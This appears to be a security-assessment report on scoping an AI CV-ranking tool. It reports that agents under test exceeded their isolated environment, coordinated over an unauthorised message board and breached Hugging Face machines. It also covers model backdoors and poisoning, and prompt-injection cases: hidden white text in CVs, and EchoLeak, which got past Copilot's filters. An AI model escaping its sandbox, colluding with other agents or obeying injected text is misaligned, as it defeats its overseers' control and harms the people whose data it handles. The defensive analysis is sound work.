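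Searching the training data for the cause is a poor defence. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that many websites publish material from outsiders, such as comments, that can end up in training data. It also notes that data on this scale is the hardest to check and that undoing the damage may require retraining from scratch. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), earlier research has shown that a backdoor's trigger need not appear in the training data, which would defeat a search for suspicious phrases. So although poisoning has an identifiable cause in principle, an investigator might never find it.

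### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest model supplier has more options than someone who can only add training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

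Here, a backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can tell the tampered model from one trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the inspector may look at.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| What the inspector can do | Submit inputs and see the outputs | Read all the weights and the training data |
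| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding sparse patterns in noisy data, are hard |
| Main weakness | Someone who reads the model may notice the added machinery | One triggered input can reveal how to make others |

The signature backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The attacker adds a small section to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, takes over the output. To find a triggering input without the key, an inspector would have to forge a signature. Forgery is infeasible as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, and much of computer security already depends on them.

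In the random-feature backdoor, the attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. The result looks like an honestly trained model even to someone who can read every weight. But the proof covers simple networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed, and these are very different from large language models.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network, by adding one layer, so that further training of the usual kind doesn't change it at all. Such training couldn't remove a backdoor from the network. But a customer like the firm would probably become suspicious, because its own fine-tuning would have no effect either.

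These results prove that certain backdoors can exist, but they are not evidence that any supplier has planted one. They also do not cover every kind of attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. A training process that installs a trigger rule from examples has in effect learned the rule from them, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same process and recover the rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked well for the attacker and resisted recovery.

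This probably covers the dishonest recruiter who adds an odd phrase to successful CVs, but it doesn't cover a dishonest employee of the supplier who edits the weights directly. It also assumes the defender has access to the weights and labelled examples of triggering inputs. The firm has neither, so Kaneko's result would mostly help the supplier, or an investigator after an incident.

### Building a model with removable parts

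The models discussed so far got their internal structure from training alone. A developer can also impose a structure, which is the most serious challenge to the idea that a learned model has no separable parts.

Maini and colleagues did this for memorisation by setting aside some neurons for each training image and switching them on only when that image came up. The network then stored the wrong labels it memorised mainly in those neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with only a minor effect on correctly labelled images. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, steering memorised passages into dedicated neurons.

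*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach from individual examples to whole subjects. In ordinary training, each example can adjust every weight, but gradient routing lets the developer decide which weights each type of example may adjust. The researchers tested this on a model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. They added neurons, directed what the model learned from stories about forests and trees into them, then deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model to repair any incidental damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the subject more effectively than training a new model without the labelled stories.

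The labels can be incomplete because related material tends to end up in the same part of the model as the labelled material. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension. They also separated two behaviours in a program that learned to move to two kinds of square in a simple grid game, and could then switch one off.

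Newer methods apply this to more realistic material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined knowledge of biology from Wikipedia to removable weights, and found that the removal withstood later attempts to teach the model that knowledge again. The method tolerates mislabelled data but uses more computing power than ordinary training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trained one model with a core and several optional modules. The model could approximate five separately trained models when its modules were switched on and off.

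These experiments disprove the strongest version of the claim by showing that some learned models have parts an engineer can remove. An assessor who knows that a supplier built its model this way should list the modules separately. But the developer has to decide what to separate before training and be able to label at least some of it. That is fairly easy for biology but much harder for a regional bias, because the decisions that taught the model to favour one region also taught it to recognise a good accountant.

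### Entanglement in the rest of the system

The same difficulty affects the system around the model. Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems have a rule that "changing anything changes everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so adding, removing or altering one input can change the weight given to the rest. Changing the settings used in training can have the same effect.

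A small example shows how this can cause the firm's problem. Suppose that past decisions gave 10 points to graduates of one university and nothing for region. A simple model trained on both facts would learn exactly that. The firm decides that the university bonus is unfair, removes the names of universities from the data and retrains. If 60% of applicants from the north went to that university and only 10% of those from the south did, the best remaining guess is 6 points for a northerner and 1 for a southerner. The firm has removed one bias and created a five-point regional gap, without anyone touching the data on region. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

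In a larger system, the person who makes the change may not think of it as a change to the model. A recruiter rewrites a job description, an employee tidies the store of past decisions, or the supplier replaces the original model with a newer version. Each of these changes can alter scores that seemed unrelated to it, so each is a reason for the firm to test the scores again.

### Ordinary software also fails across components

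An engineer may object that none of this is special to AI. Large conventional systems also fail through unanticipated interactions, which is why the NCSC recommends system-driven assessment for them. Even a single bug may have no single location. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) compared AI coding agents' successful repairs of the same bugs. The repairs changed different lines in 39–45% of cases and different files in 10–12%. Giving an agent the correct location only modestly improved its chances of fixing the bug.

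The objection is largely right, and the difference is one of degree. But the same figures show that successful repairs changed the same files in nearly nine cases out of ten, and nobody could locate the firm's regional bias that precisely. An engineer can also read the faulty code, explain why the repair works, and see which other parts of the program use that code. A trained network has no comparable divisions between behaviours unless the developer built them in. An engineer can return either kind of system to an earlier version, but this helps only if that version didn't have the fault, and the regional bias was there from the first day.

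### How the model enters the scope

For an ordinary learned model, the practical answer is to put it in the scope as one unit and describe that unit by its behaviour. The firm's draft says only "fine-tuned model" under components. A better entry would identify the version, the training file and the instructions used with it, and then set out what the unit should and shouldn't do. With illustrative figures, it might read:

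> Version 3 of the ranking model was trained on the January file of past decisions and is used with the March instructions. It returns a score from 0 to 100 and gives equally qualified applicants scores within 3 points of each other, whatever their region. It never returns text from another applicant's records.

The firm can check each of these sentences without knowing anything about the weights, although checking the one about region requires a carefully chosen set of test applicants. If a check fails, the firm can record the unit and the behaviour in the risk register and look for a remedy anywhere. It might retrain the model, reword the instructions, add a check on the output or have a person review the scores.

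The weights and the training file should keep their own entries in the asset list, because theft and tampering do happen in particular places, and the Intel capability rules still help show who could reach them. Backdoors should be listed separately among the assumptions. Testing can't rule them out, so the scope should state that the firm is relying on the supplier for this and what evidence, if any, the supplier has given.

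## Why language models do not keep the boundaries a diagram draws

The firm can test whether its model scores ordinary applicants fairly, but a dishonest applicant is a different problem because applicants write part of the text the model reads. The firm's data-flow diagram has a trust boundary between applicants and the firm's systems. This boundary protects the web application but has no effect inside the language model, although whoever drew it probably assumed it protected everything on the firm's side.

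### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens and answers by repeatedly predicting the next one. The firm's instructions and the CV arrive in the same sequence, and nothing about the CV's tokens proves that a stranger wrote them. The code can put a label in front of the CV, but the label is also made of tokens, and its effect depends on how the supplier trained the model.

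This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction from its operator and follows it. Many security specialists compare it to SQL injection, an old web attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison is dangerous.

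SQL is the language that programs use to query databases, and programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. When a recruiter searches for an applicant by surname, for example, the program first gives the database a query with a gap for the surname, then supplies the surname separately. The first step fixes the commands, so the database treats the surname as a value whatever characters it contains. David C notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

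Parameterised queries work because SQL's grammar distinguishes commands from values. English grammar doesn't make this distinction, so "Invite to interview" could be an order, a heading or a note about a past applicant. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites research showing that current models don't reliably separate instructions from data, even with careful prompting or fine-tuning.

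Developers can still make injection harder. They can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or use a second program to detect attacks. David C recommends some of these measures but warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always reword them. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the study's researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences over 90% of the time.

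Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results from tests of coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a model since replaced. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures for ten and a hundred attempts would be about 38% and 99%, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than others. An applicant may get only one attempt at each job, but the firm has 30 clients and receives CVs all year.

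### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase refers to a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in Tymshare's directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

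The billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

The compiler was acting with two sets of permissions, the customer's and Tymshare's, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare tried adding a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sets. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. Since the customer had no capability for the billing file, they could not pass one to the compiler.

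The firm's tool has a similar problem. It has permission to write scores and send invitations, and it uses that permission based on a model's answer to text that an applicant partly wrote. Hardy could fix the compiler because a programmer could make it use one permission for statistics and another for debugging output. Nobody can make the model produce part of a score on the firm's authority and part on the applicant's. David C therefore thinks that organisations can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

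"Inherently" may prove too strong, since someone could invent a model that keeps instructions and data apart. David C claims only that complete prevention may never be possible. In an assessment today, the firm should assume that its model can't separate instructions from data.

### A CV with hidden text

David C gives the example of a recruitment system in which an applicant hides an instruction in a CV. Suppose an applicant to one of the firm's clients does the same, asking for a high score in white text on a white page. The table shows the CV's path through the firm's diagram (the details are illustrative).

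| Step | Boundary crossed | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant uploads the CV | Into the firm's systems | File type, size and malicious code | The file is an ordinary document, so it passes |
| Web application passes on the text | None | None | The white text now looks like any other text |
| Prompt-assembly code sends the prompt | Out to the supplier | Secret key and encryption | The request really is from the firm, so it passes |
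| Model returns 97 | Back into the firm's systems | Is it a number from 0 to 100? | Yes, so it passes |
| Code writes the score to the client's account | None | None | The applicant tops the ranking |
| Code requests an invitation | None | Is the score high enough? | Yes |
| Email account sends the invitation | Out of the firm's systems | None | The applicant gets an interview |

The boundary between the applicant and the firm fails. The web application treats the CV as untrusted, but after the second step no part of the system distinguishes the applicant's words from the firm's. When the score comes back, the firm's code handles it as the firm's own judgement. The supplier's boundary works as intended, since nobody without the firm's key has used the model.

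Two of the harmful steps happen on internal flows, which the usual advice is to examine less closely than flows that cross a boundary. A more accurate diagram would put a trust boundary between the model and the code that acts on its score, with a note that the score is no more trustworthy than the CV.

The hidden text could also affect later applications. If the applicant gets the job, an employee might add the CV to the store of past decisions, and the tool could then retrieve it for the prompts of similar applicants. The flow from the store doesn't cross a boundary on the diagram either, so someone using the diagram to decide what to check would have no reason to check that flow.

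### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of prompt injection in a widely used product is EchoLeak, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal information by sending an employee an email (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

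Anything in the employee's messages and files that Copilot could draw on for its answer was at risk. The data crossed the boundary between the organisation's private Microsoft 365 environment and the internet, and ended up on a server that the outsider controlled. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for suspicious incoming text, its filter for links in Copilot's answers, and its list of sites from which the answers could load content.

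Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a real data leak in a product in use. However, researchers produced that leak as a demonstration, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

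The outsider in EchoLeak never logged in, and Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. An access review could therefore have found nothing wrong with the permissions. The danger came from putting an outsider's email and internal documents in the same prompt, and then letting the answer trigger a request to an outside server. The firm's tool similarly combines a stranger's CV with other employers' past decisions.

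Monitoring might not reveal such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the Deep Research service, so a company watching only its own computers could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

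### Restoring the boundary outside the model

The main counterargument is that a system can be secure even if its model isn't. Ordinary software can enforce the boundary by limiting what the model's answer can trigger. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Narisetty and colleagues point out that computer security has had a similar principle since the 1970s, under which a program that reads untrusted data loses the right to change trusted data.

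Under this rule, Copilot couldn't have used internal files while an outsider's email was in the prompt. In the firm's case, an applicant can submit a CV but isn't allowed to read other employers' records or issue invitations, so while the CV is in the prompt, the firm should leave those records out and have a person approve any invitation. The score is harder to deal with because applicants have no right to set their own scores, but the tool has to base the score on what they wrote. The firm can apply the rule only by treating the score as advice.

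*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into six designs. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan then execute:** the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside text. The text can still alter the content of an action, such as the wording of an email.
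- **Map-reduce:** a separate model call reads each document and returns something restricted, such as a number. Another step combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM:** one model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools.
- **Code then execute:** the model writes a program that uses tools and passes outside text to models without them.
- **Context minimisation:** the system removes text from the prompt when it no longer needs it, for instance by deleting a customer's question before the model words the reply.

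One of their case studies is an assistant for screening CVs, and they compare four ways to build it.

| Design | What a malicious CV can still do |
|---|---|
| One model reads all the CVs together | Promote itself or discredit other applicants |
| The model writes search queries, and ordinary search software ranks the CVs | Promote itself; if a model then summarises the top CVs, it can also affect the summary |
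| A separate model call scores each CV | Promote itself |
| One model writes a summary template, and others fill in facts from each CV | Supply false facts, such as extra years of experience |

The firm's tool is closest to the third design, because it scores one CV at a time. But it also puts past decisions in each prompt, so the calls aren't fully separate. Removing those decisions would keep one applicant's hidden text away from other applicants' scores, though it might make the rankings less accurate.

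Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't seem very worried that an applicant can still raise a CV's ranking by hiding white text in it, because an applicant could also do so by sending an impressive-looking CV. This is less reassuring for a firm that sells rankings. An interviewer can check a false qualification, but the hidden text contains no claim to check, and every applicant who cheats their way onto a shortlist may push an honest one off it.

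### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute design. To illustrate it with a feature the firm doesn't yet have, suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to summarise a CV and email the summary to a colleague, Priya.

1. A privileged model receives the recruiter's request but not the CV. It writes a short program that fetches the CV, has it summarised and emails the result to Priya.
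2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. The program gives the CV to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the summary in a variable that the privileged model can't read.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. When it computes a value from several others, the new value inherits all of their restrictions.
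5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the rules for that tool. If the action would break a rule, it blocks the action or asks the user.

Hidden text in the CV can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email because the program was complete before any model read the CV. It also can't change the recipient, because Priya's address came from the recruiter.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems of this kind combine labels by taking the intersection of the sets of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read something derived from both.

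Suppose the firm's tool scores a CV that only client X and the firm may read, and retrieves a past decision that only client Y and the firm may read. Under this rule, only the firm may read anything derived from both, so the interpreter would stop the tool from writing the score to client X's account. The firm would have to make an exception, arguing that a number from 0 to 100 reveals almost nothing about client Y's applicants, but it couldn't make that argument for a written explanation of the score.

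Automatic invitations would also be a problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example of a program that sends an email only if an account balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because sending it reveals something about the balance, even if the text doesn't mention it. The firm's tool decides whether to send an invitation using a score that depends on the CV. A system that tracked trust in the same way would treat that decision as untrusted and ask a person to approve it. The approval step would be inconvenient for the firm, but it is a safeguard the current design lacks.

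But CaMeL's tracking misses some leaks. Garby and colleagues found that a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, because CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the program changes it. They also found that information can leak when CaMeL retries a failed program, because retries happen outside the interpreter. They built their own system, Randori, on a small programming language for which they could prove that such leaks don't occur.

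### What the protection costs

Researchers usually measure these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office tasks, such as paying bills and answering messages, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended system.

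Later tests have found higher costs, though they used different models and selections of tasks.

| Test | Defence | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues, quoting CaMeL's results | CaMeL | 84% | 77% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL's label checks | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL's label checks | 70.8% | 37.5% |
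| Narisetty and colleagues, tasks under attack | Progent | 45.2% | 27.1% |

For the two banking rows, Garby and colleagues switched CaMeL's checks on and off and left the rest of the system unchanged. They used just 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are wide. They were also testing a competitor to their own system. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the same tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

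Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Attacks adapted to Progent succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. However, the researchers work for a security vendor, tested only one small model and one type of adaptive attack, and say that their adaptive attack may have been weak.

Filters can also reduce the number of tasks a model completes. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. The filter stopped every standard attack but reduced completed tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, even when there was no attack. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the standard attacks had without the filter.

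AgentDojo probably makes systems that plan ahead look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a website's request to log in before paying. CaMeL and other systems that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks, and some filters blocked so many legitimate instructions that almost no tasks succeeded. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), which surveyed 41 defences, likewise found that most can't handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

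Kolluri and colleagues think these comparisons overstate the drawbacks of systems like CaMeL. Those systems have to finish a task without human help, while the undefended systems in the comparison would, in practice, need a person to approve their risky actions. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the security rules into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals than an earlier system with the same rules. It can also ask a person to approve a source rather than each action, so an email listing ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten. Fewer requests also help security, because tired people approve things they shouldn't.

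Most of these drawbacks wouldn't affect the example firm. Its tool does the same thing with every CV, so its programmers have already written the plan in ordinary code and don't need a model to write one. The firm would lose little by scoring each CV separately, accepting only a number from the model, and requiring a person to approve invitations.

The firm still can't ensure that the score hasn't been manipulated. In both attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels couldn't help because the user wanted the file to determine the payment, just as the firm wants the CV to determine the score. Software outside the model can't detect a manipulated score, though it can limit the consequences.

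### Agents outside the assessed boundary

In an agent, a model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The firm's model isn't much of an agent, since it returns a score and ordinary code does the rest. If the firm let the model search the store and send emails itself, hidden text in a CV could affect whose records it looked up and whom it wrote to. David C's test is to imagine giving an attacker direct access to the same tools. An assessment should therefore draw the boundary around everything the agent can reach, even if its task requires only a small part of it.

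An agent can also go beyond its intended limits without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests ran in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the company's internal infrastructure and the internet, with some safeguards switched off to reveal the models' full abilities. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents weren't meant to be able to communicate with each other. The agents nevertheless reached OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private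 code repositories. The assumption of isolation was wrong because a shared service for installing software gave the agents a route to each other and to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI's staff had noticed related activity in May, but Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* says that those who dealt with an outage of the shared service in early July didn't know about the board or realise why communication between agents mattered.

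No outsider had planted instructions in this case, so a defence against prompt injection wouldn't have addressed the cause. A complete inventory might have listed the software service, but as routine infrastructure. To notice the danger, an assessor would have had to ask what an agent could do with the service, including things it wasn't built for. A small firm that uses agents can ask the same about every account, key and network connection it gives them, and then try to reach the internet from inside any environment it has described as isolated.

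## Scoping from losses instead of components

Assessors can start from a list of losses, which are outcomes the organisation can't accept, instead of an inventory. They then bring into scope anything that could contribute to a loss, even if it isn't a valuable asset, doesn't belong to the organisation or has nothing wrong with it.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the device in every one of those cars aboard, and the ferries couldn't unload until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had worked as designed, so a search for faulty parts would have found none. An analyst who started from the loss, a ferry that can't unload, would at least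 have had a reason to examine the cars on board.

### The steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the best-documented method of system-driven assessment. It treats harm as a control problem, in which a person or program in charge of something gives a harmful command or fails to give a necessary one.

The analysis begins with losses. People with a stake in the system say what they value, and the analyst turns each answer into a loss to avoid, such as loss of life or a leak of sensitive information. The analyst should describe each loss without mentioning a component or a cause, because a loss written as "death from brake failure" excludes deaths with other causes.

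Next, the analyst identifies hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. At a nuclear power station, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, while the wind and the nearby city are outside the system. Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the station must not release radioactive material".

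The analyst then draws a control structure, which has boxes and arrows like a data-flow diagram but is arranged vertically to show who has authority over what. Commands go down from a controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, and feedback goes up. Each controller relies on a process model, an internal picture of the thing it controls, which may be wrong. The drawing alone can reveal a problem, such as someone who has to make a decision without receiving the information it depends on.

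For each command, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. The handbook's main example is the automatic brake on an airliner, which can cause a hazard in four ways:

- The command is missing, so the brakes don't engage on landing.
- The command comes in the wrong situation, such as during take-off.
- The command comes too early, too late or out of order, such as long after touchdown.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long, so the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down.

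Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but that completeness covers only the ways a command can be unsafe. An analyst can still forget a loss or leave a controller off the diagram.

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could arise. For example, the brake controller might detect a landing from the speed of the wheels. On a wet runway, the tyres can slide over the water without turning fast enough, so the controller's process model still shows the aircraft as airborne and the controller doesn't brake. Other scenarios cover correct commands that have no effect, such as when a valve has failed. STPA therefore includes component failures, but it can also identify scenarios in which no component fails.

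### Adding an attacker

In 2013, William Young and Nancy Leveson extended the method to security as STPA-Sec. The early steps stay the same, and the analyst considers attackers only when writing the loss scenarios. For the airliner, Leveson and Thomas add an attacker who fakes the wheel-speed signal and another who blocks the brake command.

Threat modelling usually considers attackers much earlier than scoping from losses does. The argument for considering them later is that an organisation knows far more about its own system than about who might attack it, and that one safeguard can often prevent both accidents and attacks. For example, a gunner may mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy and fire, whether the identification signal failed or someone faked it. A second check before firing could prevent the shot in either case.

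However, STPA-Sec offers little guidance on what attackers want, what they can do and which parts of the system they can reach. The example firm would still need something like Intel's table of capabilities to judge whether a scenario is realistic.

### One loss at the example firm

Suppose the firm's founders worry that a qualified applicant will miss out because someone has manipulated the ranking. Under the handbook's rule, the manipulation is a cause and doesn't belong in the loss. A better wording is "a better-qualified applicant loses an interview to a less qualified one". This also covers the regional bias, which nobody intended. (The details of this example are illustrative.)

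Two hazards can lead to this loss. The tool may rank applicants in an order that doesn't match their qualifications, or a client may reject someone whose CV no person has read. The firm has some control over both because it designs the page where recruiters see the ranking. The control structure has four controllers.

| Controller | Command | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Updates the underlying model | Complaints from customers |
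| Firm's staff | Choose the past decisions and fine-tune the model | Test scores; complaints from clients |
| Tool | Scores applicants and invites those above a cut-off | None about whether a score was right |
| Recruiter | Sets the cut-off and rejects everyone below it | The ranked list; any CVs the recruiter opens |

The right-hand column shows that none of the four finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. The recruiter meets only people with high scores, some of whom will be good, and may well conclude that the tool works. The firm may then retrain the model on the recruiter's decisions, so one manipulated ranking can influence later ones. The firm's data-flow diagram showed an employee loading past decisions but not where those decisions came from.

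The next table applies the categories of unsafe control action to three of the commands. None of these commands has a duration, so the last category doesn't apply.

| Command | Missing | In the wrong situation | At the wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model | Staff don't retrain after finding altered records | Staff train on records that a client has altered | Staff retrain after they have finished testing |
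| Update the underlying model | The supplier doesn't fix a known weakness | An update makes the model easier to manipulate | An update arrives before the firm can test it |
| Reject applicants | No harm to a qualified applicant | The recruiter rejects people without reading their CVs | The recruiter rejects people before the firm corrects their scores |

One scenario involves all three commands. The dishonest recruiter hides a backdoor, an odd phrase, in a client's records. The employee who loads the records misses it, and the firm's tests of the fine-tuned model show nothing unusual. The supplier then replaces the underlying model. The firm fine-tunes the new version on the same records but relies on its old tests, and the new version happens to learn the phrase more strongly.

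A friend of the recruiter then applies for a job with 40 applicants. The phrase lifts the friend's CV from 25th place to first, so the 24 CVs above it each drop one place. The recruiter always sets the cut-off to allow ten interviews and rejects the other CVs unread. The applicant who would have come tenth is now eleventh and loses the interview.

This scenario brings into scope three things that the firm's first draft handled poorly. The draft listed past decisions but not who could change them before they reached the firm. It excluded the supplier's servers and didn't mention updates. It named recruiters as users but didn't cover what they do with a ranking.

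The recruiter's habit may be the easiest of the three to change. The tool could show the recruiter five CVs chosen at random from the 30 below the cut-off. The displaced applicant would have only a one-in-six chance of being among them, which is poor protection. Over many jobs, though, recruiters would probably notice good applicants with low scores, which would give the firm some of the feedback it lacks.

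The analysis doesn't explain why the new model learned the phrase more strongly, because STPA treats the model as a single unit. The firm can still act on the scenario by repeating its tests after every update.

### Strategic scenarios in ISO/IEC 27005

The event-based approach in ISO/IEC 27005 also starts from the top. According to PECB, the 2022 edition uses "risk scenario" for the whole chain of events that connects a first cause to an unwanted result. For the firm, the strategic scenarios might look like this:

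| Source of risk | Desired result | People affected | Strategic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | An interview | Other applicants; the client | The applicant hides instructions in a CV |
| Recruiter | A job for a friend | Other applicants; the client | The recruiter alters past decisions |
| Rival company | The firm's clients | The firm; its applicants | The rival corrupts rankings and publicises the errors |

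The asset-based approach then adds the details. For the dishonest recruiter, the team would establish which records the recruiter can edit, who checks them and how likely the alterations are to pass those checks. The 2022 edition also adds a clause on monitoring events that could change a scenario. The supplier's update would be such an event, because it changes how strongly the altered records affect the scores.

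This procedure probably takes less time than drawing a control structure, but it makes accidents easier to miss. Nobody intended the regional bias, so a team looking for people with motives has no obvious place to record it. For the same reason, the team could miss the recruiter's habit of rejecting applicants without reading their applications.

### FedRAMP's inclusion test

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the security of cloud services that federal agencies use, sets the unwanted outcome in advance. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This scope is broad because FedRAMP (2026) defines "information resource" to include staff and procedures as well as machines, and "handle" to include any action taken with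 information.

Other companies' resources have to pass the same test. For each one that passes, the provider documents how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, and what measures and compensating controls reduce the potential impact on customer data.

FedRAMP launched these rules on 24 June 2026, and providers could adopt them from 4 July. They already apply to services seeking their first certification under 20x, the newer of FedRAMP's two schemes. From 1 January 2027, they will also apply to services seeking their first certification under the older scheme, Rev5, and to services maintaining a certification under either scheme. A grace period lasts until a service's first independent assessment after that date.

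The test first appeared in FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), a draft meant to replace all the programme's earlier boundary guidance. FedRAMP wanted to stop using the word "boundary" for its own assessments because an agency's authorization boundary always includes things besides the cloud service, such as the agency's own equipment. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services, welcomes the change and says the old draft boundary guidance was never finished because stakeholders couldn't agree on how much protection different types of data needed.

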